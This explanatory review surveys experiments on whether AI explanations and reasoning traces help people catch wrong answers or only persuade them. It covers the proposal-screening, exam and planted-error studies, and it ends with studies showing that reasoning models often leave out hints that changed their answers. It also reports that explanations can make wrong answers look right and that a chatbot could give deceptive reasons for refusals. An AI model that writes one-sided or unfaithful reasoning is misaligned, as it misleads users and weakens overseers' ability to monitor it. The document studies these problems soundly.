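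A user can test code by running it on a case with a known answer. Someone who asked for a program that counts working days, for example, could try it on an ordinary week. A wrong result exposes a mistake, but the program could pass this test and still have a fault that appears only at the end of a leap year. A prose description of the program is more like the written maze directions, since the reader has to match each sentence to the lines of code it describes. An experienced programmer can do this with less effort than a beginner.

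A short passage from a reliable source should help people catch a factual mistake when it states the answer directly and would otherwise take time to find. It should help much less with a question such as whether a treaty increased trade, which no single sentence can settle.

Explanations should help least with forecasts. An explanation may reveal that the AI used the wrong income for a loan applicant, but it can't show whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld also point out a problem with scoring people on such tasks. Suppose two applicants have identical records, the AI predicts that both will repay, and only one does. Accepting the prediction counts as appropriate reliance for the one who repays and over-reliance for the other, although nobody could have told the two apart.

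The predictions could also fail where checking is easy. The maze experiments suggest that people will skip even a simple check if little depends on the answer. People can also check the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper asks for the price of an €80 coat after a 15% discount, and the AI calculates that 15% of 80 is 12 and answers €12. That is the discount, and the coat costs €68. A shopper who checks only the multiplication will miss the mistake because the multiplication is correct.

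## Do written explanations from language models inform people or persuade them?

Most of the pooled experiments used highlights and weights as explanations, but language models explain their answers in fluent prose, usually without being asked. These explanations give reasons to accept the answer, and they can read just as well when the answer is wrong.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that when researchers asked language models to explain incorrect answers, the explanations made those answers look right, both to people and to other models acting as judges. The models often reframed the question or mentioned only the details that supported the answer. For example, an explanation of why a mushroom is safe to eat might describe the cap and smell, which match an edible species, but leave out the ring on the stem, which does not match. The evidence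 about people is weak, though, because the human raters often disagreed with one another.

An explanation that informs people should help them tell right answers from wrong ones, while one that only persuades them will make them more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong.

### Screening real proposals

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment in MIT Solve's 2024 global health competition. MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose and offers up to $1 million in funding. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real proposals. Seventy-two of them were experts with ties to MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 came from the wider community. They decided whether each proposal was good enough for the next round, using a standard list of criteria that included both matters of fact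 and matters of opinion.

Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a bare recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, and that recommendation with written reasons. Together, the screeners made 3,002 decisions.

Four human experts provided the benchmark for these decisions, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Rejecting a proposal that the panel thought should advance counted as a false negative, and advancing one that the panel would have rejected counted as a false positive.

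Wright (2026) reports results from the latest version of the study in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Bare recommendations improved people's decisions. Adding reasons made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions. The reasons had the strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. Some of those recommendations were wrong, so screeners who read the reasons rejected substantially more proposals that the panel would have kept. Okoone notes that they also let through fewer weak proposals.

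The AI's recommendation affected agreement much more than its reasons did. By Okoone's figures, screeners' decisions matched the recommendation about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% for screeners without AI, who never saw the recommendations. The reasons mattered mainly for rejections.

The study's conclusions about explanations have become more negative over time. The 2024 version focused on how often people followed the AI. Screeners with AI were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Written reasons did not change how often screeners followed the AI when it recommended passing a proposal or failing it on factual grounds. But when it recommended failing a proposal on a matter of opinion, screeners who saw reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. This held for both experts and non-experts.

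*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference version, found that people made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without AI, but that written reasons brought no improvement over bare recommendations. The researchers also warned that the reasons might lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. The 2026 version reports an improvement only with bare recommendations.

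The most secure finding is that the reasons added no benefit, since both later versions report it. Whether people with written reasons still did better than people with no AI is less certain, because the versions differ. The benchmark is also limited because it measured agreement with four experts, and nobody knows yet which proposals will succeed. The 2024 version notes that the quality of creative work can be hard to judge even after someone has put the idea into practice. A panel with conventional tastes would count a screener's support for an odd but excellent idea as a mistake.

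### Changing the style of the argument

Persuasive wording may be the problem, and plainer explanations may be safer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had GPT-4o write neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations for three groups of participants. A fourth group saw only the AI's prediction. The 320 participants judged either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. The AI was right about three-quarters of the time on income and about two-thirds of the time on students.

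Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the four groups (*p* = 0.44). Reliance did differ (*p* = 0.03). People who saw written explanations followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, as one would expect from persuasion. The extra right answers they accepted roughly made up for the extra wrong ones.

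Further analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, so the findings need to be replicated. The delay may also be larger than measured, because the text appeared word by word and the recorded times exclude any reading people did before all of it was on the screen.

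The experiment is hard to apply to chatbots for two reasons. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, and the extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language that a commercial chatbot would be less likely to use. The neutral explanations are closer to what people see every day, and they didn't make people significantly more accurate either.

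*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared ChatGPT's explanations to highlights and to explanations written by people. The 136 participants judged an AI's answers to questions about short texts, and half the answers were wrong. Two groups that saw no explanations scored higher than the group that saw ChatGPT's, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant overall.

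People who trusted the AI more and found the explanations more satisfying tended to score worse. People scored highest when shown the lowest-rated explanations, a type of computed highlight. The study's design partly explains this, because distrust helps when half of the answers are wrong. Still, this is another reason not to judge an explanation by how much people like it.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

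Experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, described in detail in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), found that written explanations can be harmful in one task and very useful in another. One task used visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. The other used logic questions from the American law school admission test.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing a written or heatmap explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

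The AI's answer alone can also make people more confident, at least when they haven't already committed to an answer of their own. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. These experiments tested advice rather than explanations, so if a study compares explained advice with no AI at all, any overconfidence it finds could come from the advice and not the explanation.

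Cohen and colleagues then gave the puzzles to 100 people and the logic questions to 80, split into groups of 20. Each group saw a different kind of help. The table compares people who saw a language model's written explanation with people who saw the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The acceptance figures for the logic questions are calculated from the groups' overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy, which was 60%.

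| Task and display | AI's mistakes that people corrected | AI's right answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, probability | 37.5% | 75.8% |
| Puzzles, written explanation | 16.2% | 84.2% |
| Logic questions, probability | 35.0% | about 55% |
| Logic questions, written explanation | 47.5% | about 89% |

On the puzzles, people with a written explanation accepted more right answers but corrected fewer mistakes, as we would expect if the explanations persuaded them. On the logic questions, they accepted more right answers and also corrected more mistakes, so they were better at telling right from wrong. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 55.5% for people who saw an explanation by a human expert. They were also the only group more accurate than the AI.

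SmarterArticles connects the contrast to how easily people can check an explanation. If the model claims that an argument confuses correlation with causation, the reader can check the passage. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check because the reader has to turn the words back into shapes. Similarly, people in the maze experiments found written directions harder to use than a drawn route.

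This account fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known. It also has to explain why written arguments failed on logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment but worked in this one. Cohen and colleagues changed the model and the style of explanation between the two tasks, so the difference in results may not come from the task.

Each group had 20 people, so a larger study could easily produce different results. The difference in how often people corrected the AI's mistakes on the puzzles narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The researchers first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*. In August 2026 they revised it under a new title and concluded that no single kind of help works everywhere. The success on logic questions also needs to be replicated. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025) in which help from a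 language model that was wrong half the time improved people's accuracy on such questions by 10%, but left them 4% less accurate than the model.

### Checking facts

Readers can judge the argument in a logic question using only the question itself, but to judge a factual claim they often have to know the facts already or look them up. If a chatbot explains that a bridge opened in 1932 because the city needed jobs, the explanation about jobs doesn't help the reader check the date.

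Si and colleagues (2024) compared language models' explanations with retrieved passages as aids to fact-checking, and also tested explanations that gave both sides. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that showing why a claim might be true alongside why it might be false reduced over-reliance on the model's wrong predictions. This suggests that one-sided explanations contribute to over-reliance. Readers who see only the case for an answer have to work out the case against it themselves, and may not try.

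Reading arguments for and against an answer can make people more cautious without necessarily helping them decide which argument is better. In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, people who read both sides were more cautious than people who read full reasoning traces, but no more accurate.

Explanations can also distort how reliable people think a model is. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), summarised by Marusich and colleagues, people who read a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. The study compared people's confidence in the model's answers with the model's own confidence. The length of explanations may contribute, but its effect is hard to separate from that of style. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which prompts for different persuasive styles produced texts of very different lengths, and limiting the length could make the texts less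 persuasive. In their own experiment, explanations in all three styles were of similar length, so length can't account for any differences between the styles.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Over-reliance rates don't capture cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) studied such cases with 160 people who identified the architectural styles of buildings. Some worked without AI, and others got the AI's advice either alone, with a correct explanation, or with an incorrect one. Afterwards, the participants did the task without help.

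People who had seen incorrect explanations with correct advice did worse once they were on their own, and they used flawed reasoning when describing how to tell the architectural styles apart. For example, suppose an AI correctly labels a church as Gothic but cites its rounded arches, which are typical of the older Romanesque style. Someone who accepts the label is right about that church, but if they remember the rule, they will mislabel the next Romanesque church.

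Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. They also found that incorrect explanations made people perform worse while they still had the AI's help. The result matters most for people who use AI to learn, such as students and new employees, because they may not know enough to notice an incorrect explanation. Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2024), in which incorrect explanations misled people with no knowledge of the subject.

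This experiment shows that an explanation can be unsafe to learn from even when its answer is correct. The harm depends on how often a model gives bad reasons for correct answers, which the experiment did not measure because the researchers supplied the incorrect explanations on purpose.

### Why prose might persuade

One proposed cause is that people take fluent writing as a sign of competence. This is a reasonable shortcut with human writers, since someone who can write clearly about drug interactions has usually studied them, but it is less reliable with language models, which can write clearly about almost anything. Wright reports that Lane and colleagues also see an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing account of it.

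None of these experiments tests fluency on its own. Marusich and colleagues came closest by varying the style at random, but their neutral explanations were fluent too. A cleaner test would present the same reasons in both polished and clumsy prose.

People may also judge an explanation by how well its parts fit together, because checking the facts is harder. In the 2025 version of the proposal study, Lane and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI more when its reasons were more persuasive and more consistent across the criteria. They concluded that people use coherence as a shortcut. But the experiment randomly assigned only whether people saw reasons, not how coherent those reasons were. A weak proposal might fail on every criterion, in which case the AI's reasons for rejecting it would be consistent and people would have good grounds to agree.

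People may also rely on the written reasons instead of checking the proposal themselves. The latest version of the study found that the reasons made people less likely to correctly overrule a bad recommendation, and it attributes this to such reliance. The 2024 version, which tracked mouse clicks, found that screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had written reasons. This shows that some people do use the reasons to question the AI. It doesn't show that making people click more would help, since some may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

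According to Okoone, the researchers link the stronger effect on rejections to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Another possible reason is that rejecting a proposal is easy to defend, because it commits nobody to spending money. A screener who is unsure can reuse the AI's argument against the idea.

The way developers train language models may be another cause. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, they may reward the one that sounds more convincing. Training could then make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. The experiments above can't confirm this because they don't compare the same model with and without this training.

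### When the AI is usually right

A reasonable defence of persuasion is that a good AI is right most of the time, so anything that makes people follow it more should improve their decisions on balance. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work. In the study, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

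Explanations raise accuracy by 6.3 points in the 73% of cases where the AI is right, which adds about 4.6 points to overall accuracy. To cancel this gain, they would have to lower accuracy by about 17 points in the 27% of cases where the AI is wrong (4.6 ÷ 0.27). With a more accurate AI, that loss would have to be larger.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. Missing a serious illness is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test, and a competition for new ideas may lose more by rejecting a brilliant one than by giving a weak one a second look. However, Okoone reports that Lane and colleagues suggest explanations that push people towards rejection could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where an organisation may prefer to be cautious.

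The defence also undermines the case for human review. If people should nearly always follow the AI, an organisation could save their time by applying its answers automatically. The main reason to pay a reviewer is to catch wrong answers, and a persuasive explanation makes them harder to catch. Even a model that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only half the time about a rare disease or a recent change in the law, and its explanations could sound equally confident on those topics.

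People may also carry what they have read into later decisions, as Spitzer and colleagues found, and a score for accepting right answers doesn't measure that harm. Finally, the defence depends on whoever controls the AI wanting its users to be right. Danry and colleagues (2025), whose work Marusich and colleagues cite, found that deceptive explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones do. A company that wants customers to give up on valid refund claims, for example, could have its chatbot write a convincing reason for every refusal.

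## Does reading a model's step-by-step reasoning help people spot wrong answers?

Most of the explanations in the last section were justifications for an answer the model had already given. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and often includes false starts and corrections, so a reader might be able to find the line where the model went wrong. For example, if the model's count of the tiles needed for a bathroom wall looks too high, the trace might show that the model didn't subtract the area of the window.

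Many products show only a summary of the reasoning trace, but Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 give developers the full text, according to Conklin and North (2026) in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*. It is also unclear how many people read traces when they can. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine people said they reviewed traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had picked people who knew reasoning models well.

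### Hard science questions

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues compared full traces with bare answers on mistakes that a model had really made. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but had no other way to check the answer, so they chose questions that few participants could solve. The answers and traces came from DeepSeek R1. Each participant saw one of five displays, with about 25 people in each group:

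- the bare answer
- the answer with R1's full trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, for which the researchers set a limit of 250 words
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations afterwards. Four of the eight questions were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

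| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

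Some of these figures vary by about a point between different parts of the paper, which makes no difference to the comparisons below.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that traces can make wrong answers harder to detect. Their figures for the full trace don't support this. People accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers with the trace and 54.2% without it. They accepted more answers overall with the trace, but only because they accepted more right ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by *d′*, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.6. The claim about persuasion fits the one-sided explanation better. People who read it accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, though the increase was much larger for right answers.

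Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their table, false trust is highest among people who saw only the answer, so every kind of explanation improved on the answer alone by this measure. They attribute the high rate to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, since people who saw only the answer did little better than guessing.

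The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of traces on how many wrong answers people accept, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. On a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent, a full trace could have lowered or raised acceptance of wrong answers by up to 14 percentage points. The same calculation puts the increase in acceptance of right answers between 2 and 28 points, which is better evidence of an effect. However, this is one comparison among many, and the judgments were not really independent because each person made eight.

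The significance tests in the paper's appendix compare each display only with the two-sided explanation, so they don't show whether the full trace helps people more than the bare answer. People who read two-sided explanations judged answers more accurately than people who saw bare answers (*p* = 0.032), but they did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers (*p* = 0.156). They did accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people who read one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.017). Readers of two-sided explanations and readers of the full trace did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how many right or wrong answers they accepted.

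Even the gain in accuracy from two-sided explanations is uncertain. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, it was 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. People who read the trace were just as accurate as those who read two-sided explanations, and people who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues nevertheless call the two-sided explanation the only display that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

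One of the paper's examples suggests why arguments on both sides may not help people decide which side is right. The problem was to evaluate an integral, and the AI's answer was correct. The argument against it listed possible mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting to halve a result, but didn't point to any in the solution. Someone could write a similar list for almost any calculation, right or wrong.

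### What readers knew beforehand

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the answer at once, might work it out with more time, or couldn't solve the question. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments for each of these responses.

| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
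| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer had to enter it before they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two. They did best with the bare answer or the summary. A long trace may have led some of them to abandon a correct answer, but few participants knew any answers, so these percentages are based on very few judgments. Palod and colleagues write that traces and summaries seemed most helpful to people who knew the answer, but the table does not show this for full traces.

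Full reasoning traces were associated with better judgments among people who were unsure or couldn't solve the question. This is surprising, because these people were the least able to check the mathematics. They may have noticed signs of trouble in the text, such as the model repeatedly changing its approach.

The helpfulness ratings offer a partial test of that idea. After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Trace readers had accepted 86.7% of the answers when they said yes and 35.6% when they said no. The paper's other figures imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace helpful and about 56% when they didn't. So whether people found a trace helpful was closely tied to whether they accepted the answer, but only weakly to whether the answer was right. Because the ratings came after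 the judgments, some people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

People called the full trace helpful for understanding the model in 56.5% of cases and the one-sided explanation in 83.0%, even though a different model had written the explanation after the answer. In this experiment, people accepted the most wrong answers when they read the one-sided explanation, the text they found most helpful.

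### The work of reading a trace

Raw reasoning traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate the reasoning behind five answers to questions about events in a person's life. A quarter of them read raw traces from DeepSeek R1, and the others read summaries of those traces, explanations based on them, or short traces that a program built from the relevant facts.

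Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they could follow every step without confusion. Raw traces scored 3.46, summaries 4.54, explanations 4.28 and the program's traces 4.84. For mental demand, raw traces scored 4.65 out of 5, summaries 2.87 and explanations 2.92. For frustration, raw traces scored 4.58, summaries 2.04 and explanations 2.42.

The differences in comprehension and frustration were statistically significant. The differences in mental demand between raw traces and summaries (*p* = 0.055) or explanations (*p* = 0.21) were not, which is odd for gaps of almost two points on a five-point scale. The questions were also simple enough for anyone to answer from a short list of facts. A raw trace for a hard physics problem would presumably take more mental effort to read.

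Bhambri and colleagues did not ask anyone to find a mistake, so their ratings measure how much effort a trace takes to read but not how much it helps the reader. Palod and colleagues' results suggest that easier text is not always more useful. Their participants judged 60.4% of answers correctly when they read traces and 56.2% when they read summaries, though this difference could easily be chance.

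In its trace for the integral example, R1 derived a symmetry rule, checked it again, and then worked through the integration line by line. The summary replaced the integration with the words "After performing the necessary calculations" and gave the result. If R1 had dropped a minus sign in that calculation, someone reading only the summary could not have found the error.

Schröppel (2026) tried to make traces easier to read without shortening them this way. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a model divided its solutions to maths problems into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, assumptions and an intermediate result. People rated these traces as more useful and easier to use than ordinary ones. However, Conklin and North cite an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which people viewed reasoning traces more favourably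 but performed no better with them.

### Errors planted in short solutions

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, directly measured how well people find errors. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, drawing the problems from collections of school-level arithmetic, factual questions that combine several pieces of information, and logic puzzles. The researchers kept the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

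In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. They could pick the step with the error, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell.

| Format | Planted errors noticed | Planted errors located | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | People who found it most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
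| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| A plan, then the solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| A series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| A general template, then the solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The remaining five people saw no difference between the formats.

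Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller problems but find errors better in plain steps. Their results support the second claim for locating errors, but not for noticing them. People noticed between 92% and 96% of planted errors in every format, and the rate was lowest for plain steps. They located 21 of 24 errors in plain steps, but only 12 of 24 when the solution began with a plan. That difference is probably real (an exact test on these counts gives *p* ≈ 0.01), although six formats allow many such comparisons and the paper reports no significance tests. The advantage of plain steps over a series of smaller problems is less clear.

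People wrongly flagged 8% of correct solutions written in plain steps, 19% of those with a plan and 21% of those divided into smaller problems. These percentages come from only two, five and five false alarms, so they could easily change in a larger study.

The preference for structure was also slight. Thirteen people found plans the most helpful format overall, and 11 chose plain steps. Plain steps were the most common choice for detecting errors. Splitting the question into smaller problems was the most common choice for locating errors and for evaluating a solution critically.

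Seeing any kind of reasoning may make people less inclined to check further. Participants rated whether they would verify the reasoning before a real decision, from 1 (definitely would) to 5 (would not). Ratings averaged 1.84 for the direct answer and between 2.30 and 2.64 for the other formats. These are stated intentions, which people may not act on.

The formats also did not lead people to the same part of a solution. Lim and colleagues asked people which step mattered most for the answer and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The six formats scored from 0.11 to 0.37, so the layout would give little guidance to someone with time to check only one step.

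### Missing steps

A missing step is harder to spot than a wrong calculation because it isn't on the page. For example, an AI planning a train journey might work out that there are eight minutes between one train's arrival and the next one's departure, and conclude that this is enough time to change. The arithmetic may be correct, but the plan fails if the platforms are a ten-minute walk apart and the AI left out the walk.

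Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people notice different kinds of faulty reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's judgment of whether the behaviour was acceptable, along with its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and edited the rest to remove an important step, add a contradiction or add an invented detail.

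People reported an error in 69.0% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also wrongly reported one in 15.5% of the sound chains. Compared with sound chains, a missing step raised the reporting rate by about 24 percentage points and a contradiction raised it by more than 53.

Missing steps were also the most common fault when the researchers used GPT-5.2 to examine reasoning from six models. Some of these omissions may not be errors. People often leave out obvious steps, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have filled in a gap without considering it a mistake.

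AI checkers had the same weakness. In repeated runs on a smaller set of chains, a model identified every contradiction but only 28.4% of the missing steps. When the researchers asked a checker specifically about missing steps, it found 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

### Agreement and scrutiny

Park and colleagues also asked people how much they agreed with the AI's judgment. People who agreed more were less likely to report an error in the reasoning (a correlation of −0.29). When the reasoning was faulty, people who missed the fault rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 given by people who read sound reasoning. People who noticed the fault averaged 3.30.

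One explanation is that people check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. A reader who already thinks that someone behaved badly may not examine the reasons for condemning them. But participants looked for errors before they rated their agreement, so finding a bad argument may have made them agree less. Park and colleagues say that their results don't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention. To test that, researchers could ask people what they think of a situation before showing them the AI's reasoning.

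The researchers set the tone of each reasoning chain, which makes the effect of tone easier to interpret. People reported errors in 50.4% of chains with cautious wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Their agreement and trust hardly changed. But these averages appear to include chains with sound reasoning, so part of the drop could be due to fewer false alarms. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general without making them worse at telling faulty reasoning from sound reasoning.

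### From planted errors to real answers

People noticed more than 90% of the planted errors in Lim and colleagues' experiment, but those who read full traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers. Several differences between the tasks could explain this gap.

The problems with planted errors were easier. GPT-5 had solved each of them six times, and many were simple enough for a participant to solve unaided. Participants also saw the same problem in six versions, so a sum that differed in one version would stand out. Most users have only one trace and no correct version to compare it with.

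The solutions were also short, averaging fewer than four steps. Conklin and North cite a collection of 1,260 real reasoning traces that contains about 247,700 steps, or nearly 200 per trace. Those steps are shorter, but each trace is still far more to read. Someone who can find one wrong step among four may stop reading a trace of several pages before reaching the error.

A planted error is also confined to one part of otherwise sound reasoning. In real use, a model can misread the question and then get every later step right. For example, someone asks how much they will pay in total on a loan, and the model calculates only the interest. A reader who checks each calculation will find no errors, and has to reread the question to notice the mistake.

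A false step in the reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong, because a model may correct the slip later or reach the right answer despite a faulty argument. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between whether a reasoning trace is correct and whether its answer is correct. Park and colleagues deliberately made faults in the reasoning independent of whether the final judgment was right, so participants could be excellent at finding faults and still not know which judgments to accept.

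Finally, people in these studies knew they were looking for errors, and errors were common. Everyday users aren't told to look for errors and usually see fewer of them, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 5 of 100 solutions contain an error and a reader performs as Lim and colleagues' participants did with plain steps, noticing 92% of errors and wrongly flagging 8% of sound solutions. The reader would flag about five faulty solutions and seven sound ones. At the rates for solutions divided into smaller problems, the reader would flag about five faulty solutions and 20 sound ones, and would have to check all 25 to find out which were faulty.

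## Is the displayed reasoning what produced the answer?

A reader can find no fault in a reasoning trace and still not know why the model gave its answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two laptops to buy and mentions liking the look of the first. The chatbot recommends the first, and its trace discusses only battery life and weight. If the chatbot would have recommended the second laptop without that remark, the trace is unfaithful because it leaves out what decided the answer, even if everything it says about battery life and weight is true.

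Nobody can detect this from a single trace. Researchers have to compare what the model does with and without the remark.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

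Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

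The faithfulness rate is the number of traces counted in step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3. According to Young, it was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a trace is complete. When further training made models use such hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

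### Newer models, and different judges

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several released around the start of 2026. The 498 questions covered school subjects, professional knowledge and graduate-level science, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

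DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of what counts as a mention could explain the gap. So the higher rates in 2026 don't show that models have become more faithful.

Young also scored the same traces in two ways. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three language models judged only the traces where it found none.

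| What the hint claimed | Rate by the single judge | Rate by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

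The professor's hint shows why the choice matters. A trace might note that a professor favours option B and then use the chemistry to argue for B. The word search counts that as a mention, but the judge may decide that the argument didn't depend on the professor. Young concludes from the first column that models leave out social pressure more often than rule-breaking, but in the second column the professor's hint has the highest rate. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that rates also depend on where and how a cue about the user's preferences reaches the model.

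Outside researchers can't easily repeat these tests on the leading commercial models, because most developers no longer release the full traces.

The test also misses hints that influence a model without changing its answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told open models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. On average, a hint added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the hinted answer. Adding 2, for example, would raise a probability of 40% to 83%, but one of 5% to only 28%. In the second case the answer would usually stay the same, so the test would not count the hint as an influence.

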